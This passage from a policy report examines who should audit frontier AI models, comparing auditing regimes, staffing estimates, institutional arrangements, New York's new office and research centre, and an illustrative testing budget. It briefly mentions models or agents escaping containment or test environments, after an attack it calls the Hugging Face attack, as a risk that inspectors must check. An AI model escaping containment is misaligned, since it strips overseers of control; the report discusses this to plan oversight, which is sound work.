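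The states have built the first part of this. California's emergency office has a portal where developers and the public can file reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York has a new office to enforce its law and a university centre to evaluate models. But California's officials may not see every report. The state's law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, allows developers to follow a designated federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require them to tell the state. If the federal government adopted such a rule, it would need to pass the reports on quickly, or a state could first learn about an incident from the news.

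## Who should do the testing, and what staff, equipment and money it takes

A state office that receives an incident report needs someone who can tell whether the developer's account is right. Capability tests and inspections need such people too. Governments can employ them, appoint them from outside, or let developers hire private firms. Other industries have long used all three arrangements.

### Nine industries compared

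In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes to work out who should test advanced AI. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

For each regime, the study recorded who writes the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it. It then rated the industry high, medium or low on factors that might explain the arrangement. It couldn't measure most of these factors directly, so it used stand-ins, such as the British government's register of national risks for harm to outsiders and salaries for the rarity of auditors' skills.

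Public bodies did more of the auditing where accidents could badly harm outsiders, the risk was uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with a few large firms, where there are fewer audits to do. They were most involved in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors.

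Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need deep access to the model. Private firms could review a developer's management and security and run simpler tests through the ordinary product, under public oversight.

The comparison describes what governments do, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure how well any of the regimes performs, so those practices may not work. Their method also gives little indication of where AI belongs among the nine. On a scale from 1 to 3, advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on the assumptions. The low end is just above the score for credit ratings, and the high end is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity.

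The secrecy of the results is a better argument for their recommendation. Only a few people with security clearance should handle the hazardous parts of a weapons test, whatever other industries do. Standard question sets produce fewer results that must be kept secret, and competition among private firms might improve these question sets.

The proposed division of work already looks out of date on security audits. In 2024, such an audit meant checking that outsiders couldn't get at a model or its data, which commercial firms know how to do. Since the Hugging Face attack, inspectors also need to check whether a model can escape its containment. This check requires access to the developer's strongest models, so it makes more sense to treat it as one of the deep-access tests and leave the rest of the security work to private firms.

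### Estimates of the public staff required

Stein and colleagues estimated the number of public employees in two ways. They first counted the people who do comparable work in US agencies, then scaled each count to the size of the American generative AI industry, which had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Public staff who audit | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 600–900 |
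| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | About 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings | About 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States may need hundreds of auditors if AI turns out to be as critical as nuclear power or aviation. But the largest figure in the table depends on a rough estimate. The method turns about 40 people into more than 1,000 because American nuclear plants are estimated to spend well under a billion dollars a year on cybersecurity. Revenue is also an odd basis for the calculation, because the method would double the number of testers if AI companies doubled their sales without releasing any more models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits.

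Their other estimate is more useful for planning. They asked eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to audit one model. The specialists answered in the first half of 2024 for a period one to three years ahead, assuming the risk was high.

| Work on one model | Who should do it | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard question sets | Private firms | 1–3 for a week |
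| Cybersecurity tests | Mostly private firms | 2–5 for a month |
| Attempts by weapons experts to draw out dangerous knowledge | Public staff or experts they appoint | 10–100 for a month |
| Deep-access tests of dangerous abilities | Public staff or experts they appoint | 10–100 for a month |
| Judging the results of the model tests | Public staff or experts they appoint | 3–20 for a month |

The last three rows, plus two to five people to manage the project, add up to 25 to 225 person-months per model. A regulator that received 30 models a year, as in the earlier example of five developers, would need about 60 to 560 people. Adding up the extremes exaggerates the range, but even 60 people is far more than a few specialist hires.

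Governments may need less testing capacity of their own as they gain experience. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity learned enough from continued access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines, which let private auditors take over some of the work. This suggests that governments should start by doing many of the difficult tests themselves and delegate them once they know what a good test looks like.

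### Six places to put the testers

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Main advantage | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator's own laboratory | The regulator | The people who find a danger can act on it | Specialist jobs stay vacant and reviews run late |
| A separate testing institute | The government | It can recruit specialists and win developers' trust | Its findings don't change any decision |
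| A federally funded research centre | The agency that sponsors it | Secure facilities already exist | Its experts know weapons but have little practice with new models |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Firms compete and can pay market salaries | Developers move to the most lenient verifier |
| Independent audits | The developer | Existing audit firms can start quickly | Auditors approve the paperwork and miss the danger |
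| An industry body | The body itself, under a government supervisor | Members' fees pay for specialists | Its rules stop where the largest members object |

A regulator's own laboratory is the easiest to hold accountable, because one body has both the evidence and the power to act on it. This arrangement suits an agency that tests enough models to keep its specialists in practice. A small country might see only a few frontier models a year that another government hasn't already tested, so it would do better to share a laboratory.

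Developers may speak more openly to a testing institute, since it can't punish them. But someone has to pass its findings to an official who can use them, and the pause on CAISI's reports in June 2026 showed how easily that can stop.

Federally funded research centres are private or university-run organisations that work for the US government under long contracts. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that they help decide which models the American framework covers. They would also be especially useful for biology and chemistry, where public laboratories have decades of experience with the weapons that testers worry about. They would still need the developer's model and people who know how to get the best performance out of it.

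Two California bills from 2025 would have organised a private market for certifying and auditing AI. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself if someone later sued over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report misconduct.

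Legal protection gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it can also lead them to look for a lenient verifier. Credit ratings had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later collapsed. A regulator can revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it has staff who can recognise a lenient test.

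Illinois chose to require audits, starting in 2028. The law itself takes effect at the start of 2027, The Paypers reports. The audits check compliance, so they may establish that a developer followed its safety framework without showing that the framework was any good.

Both private arrangements would work better if developers paid for their auditors but didn't choose them. Stein and colleagues note that auditors selected by a company have a reason to be lenient, so that it hires them again, while those appointed by the government have a reason to do good work. Some of the best evidence comes from a trial they cite in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than the ones factories had hired themselves,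 and the factories they audited then polluted less. A state could copy this by collecting a fee from each AI developer and drawing the auditor from an approved pool.

An industry body such as the one Hassabis proposed could also collect fees and pay market salaries. Ramzanali and Lenhart say it would lack legal backing and a government supervisor. Congress could provide both, but the supervisor would need its own specialists to know whether the industry body was doing its job.

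### What happened when Boeing checked its own aircraft

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees in one unit checked parts of the company's designs for the FAA. For the 737 MAX, the delegated work included checking MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor.

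During development, Boeing let the software act at lower speeds and move the tail further. Key FAA staff did not fully understand these changes. Wrong sensor readings then set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. About 45 FAA employees oversaw the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's special unit. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

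The FAA was a large, experienced regulator. In Stein and colleagues' comparison, it has about 1,800 people who certify and inspect, and aviation ranks second for public involvement. The large staff didn't help, because too few people who understood the software were reviewing it and the agency was relying on outdated information about the design. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information. The law also bars the FAA from delegating some findings about critical design features until the agency has validated the assumptions about how pilots will react.

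AI developers already do most of the testing of their own models, and they change those models much faster than Boeing changes an aircraft. A regulator that relies on their results should therefore require them to report any change that could affect a result, and should repeat some of the tests itself.

Repeating only a few tests can miss unsound results. Suppose a developer submits 40 test results, four of them unsound. If the regulator picks eight at random to repeat, it has a 61% chance of including at least one unsound result. If it repeats 16, the chance rises to 88%. Officials could improve the odds by focusing on the results that matter most to the decision, as long as the developer can't predict which ones they will choose.

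These figures also hold only if the regulator can recognise an unsound test when it repeats one. If its engineers are worse at elicitation than the developer's, they may get the same low score and take it as confirmation. A regulator that delegates testing therefore needs fewer specialists, but they have to be just as good.

### New York separates power from expertise

New York is trying a different combination, with a new office that has legal powers and a university centre that has scientists. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that large developers must register with DIGIT and send it a catastrophic-risk assessment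 every quarter.

Developers also pay the state a charge that covers DIGIT's administrative costs, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. DIGIT's funding should therefore grow with its work. WRFA reports that DIGIT made its first full-time hire, a deputy director, in September 2026, less than four months before the law takes effect. Employees of the financial regulator who know technology and cybersecurity had already begun the work, and the state promised more full-time staff.

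The scientists belong to the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The center started with $55 million, including a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state, according to the state university system (SUNY, 2026). More than 80 researchers from across New York will contribute. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a consortium with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment (ABC Color, *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU*, 2026).

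The centre will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. This could work well. If a developer claimed that its agents couldn't leave their test environment, the centre's scientists could tell DIGIT what evidence to ask for. Greg Morrisett, one of the centre's leaders, mentioned the problem of agents escaping in CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. He wants to prevent it by adapting formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software behaves as intended.

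The centre's main weakness is its limited access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists can therefore test a model that is already on sale, but not one in development. DIGIT will receive the quarterly assessments and may pass them to other government authorities. How much the centre learns could depend on whether a unit of a state university counts as a government authority.

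Another difficulty is that universities reward new discoveries, while a regulator needs someone to run much the same test on every new model, record the result carefully and be available when a developer disputes it. Researchers with teaching duties and their own projects may not want that job, so the centre would probably need permanent engineers as well as professors.

DIGIT must publish a yearly report on incidents and the safety of frontier models. If the report mostly counts incidents and summarises what developers wrote, the expertise in Binghamton isn't reaching the office. It would be a much better sign if DIGIT named a framework the scientists found inadequate and explained what the developer changed.

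### A minimum unit

The earlier steps suggest what a regulator needs for its own tests. It can borrow some of this from other agencies.

| Need | What it is for | Can the regulator borrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Running capability tests, and recognising when a developer stopped too early | Hardly, because every review needs them |
| Cyber specialists | Building simulated networks and judging attacks on safeguards | Partly, from a national cybersecurity agency |
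| Biologists and chemists | Choosing tasks and judging whether an answer would work | Yes, from health and defence laboratories |
| Staff with security clearance | Reading intelligence about attackers and the hazardous parts of results | Partly, but some of the people who decide must have clearance |
| Isolated computing | Running published models and risky tests away from the internet | Yes, if a national laboratory has spare capacity |
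| Secure rooms | Storing and discussing dangerous findings | Yes, near another agency that has them |
| Lawyers and inspectors | Demanding records, visiting developers and defending decisions | The regulator probably has them already |
| Duty officers | Reading urgent reports at any hour | Partly, from an emergency office |

The staffing need in the last row is easy to underestimate. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays are included.

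The following budget is an illustration, not an estimate for any real agency. It assumes a unit of 40 people that does 12 full reviews a year and gives other models a short test. The salaries of the engineers and cyber specialists come from the 2024 averages that Stein and colleagues collected, and the cost of a test run comes from the earlier calculation for AISI's simulated network. The other salaries, the overheads and all other prices are assumptions.

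| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 22 testers | 12 engineers at $182,000, six cyber specialists at $123,000, and four biologists and chemists at $150,000, plus 50% for benefits and offices | $5.3 million |
| 18 other staff | Four containment engineers at $123,000, three lawyers at $150,000, and three inspectors, five duty officers and three managers at $120,000, plus 50% | $3.4 million |
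| Test runs on developers' computers | Ten tasks per review, each run 100 times at $230 | $2.8 million |
| Isolated computing | 64 AI chips at $3 an hour, all year | $1.7 million |
| Secure rooms | Construction spread over several years, plus running costs | $1 million |
| Simulated networks | Building new ones and repairing old ones | $2 million |
| Outside specialists | Attacks on safeguards and containment | $3 million |
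| **Total** | | **About $19 million** |

With 22 testers, each full review gets 22 person-months of work. That is close to the bottom of the specialists' range in Stein and colleagues' survey, so 22 testers is a minimum. Giving 30 models a year a full review would take 55 testers and proportionally more test runs and outside help, raising the total to about $36 million.

Pay is the least certain assumption. Leading developers can offer far more than these averages, and they recruit from the same small group of people. One person who worked on Singer and colleagues' report about California's law has since joined the state's emergency office, while others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the 12 engineers cost twice as much, the total would rise by $3.3 million. That is a lot for one unit, but missing a dangerous model because the engineers were inexperienced would be much worse.

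The budget leaves out trials with people. Repeating the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, with 300 people in each group, would take almost 89,000 hours of participants' time. At $25 an hour, that would cost about $2.2 million, not including staff, equipment and a laboratory. Governments could share the cost of an occasional large trial, since a virus behaves the same way in every country.

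### What existing institutions have

Official figures show the rough scale of the main public testers, but the figures are old. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, and promised the institute priority access to a £300 million national computing network. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 budget year, about half the cost of the illustrative unit. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that number included lawyers, policy specialists and administrative assistants.

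A starting budget, a yearly allowance and a headcount can't be compared directly. We also can't tell from them how many people at these institutions could run a dangerous-capability test in late 2026, or how much isolated computing CAISI and the AI Office have. Publishing both numbers would give outsiders a much better idea of which reviews to trust, and governments could do it without revealing any test questions.

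New York's $55 million would pay for the illustrative unit for almost three years. But the centre also has to do research on medicine and scientific discovery, so it can't spend all the money on testing.

### Rules ahead of testing in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries rates them higher on institutions than on technical ability. It grades each country from S, the highest, to D on 22 indicators, and treats the top two grades as a sign of relatively stable arrangements. Those two grades make up 51% of the grades for laws, coordination and other institutional matters, but 34% of the grades for technical safety and evaluation.

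These are percentages of grades, not of countries. Each of the two groups has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 grades per group. About 49 of the grades for institutions were high, compared with about 33 of those for technical safety. The technical grades also vary a lot between indicators. Eleven countries did well on safety research, but only five had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI.

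The assessment relies on public evidence, so researchers recorded a "No" when they found no sign of an arrangement, even though it might exist in secret. This probably exaggerates the gap, because a government has to publish its laws but has good reasons to hide a test of whether models can help build a weapon. Outsiders can examine little of the classified American cyber benchmark, for example.

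Other scoring rules make countries look more capable than their regulators are. Several of the technical indicators give credit for work by any domestic institution, including companies, so a country can earn points for safety tests that a company published even if no official knows how to use them. France, Germany and Italy also get credit for EU laws, although applying those laws to frontier models depends mainly on the Commission's staff in Brussels.

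The figure of five countries needs particular care, because a country can get one of the top two grades for deployment controls only if it has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country whose regulator has excellent inspectors but no reason to intervene would not qualify. Banning a chatbot over privacy could be enough, even if the regulator had never tested a model for dangerous capabilities.
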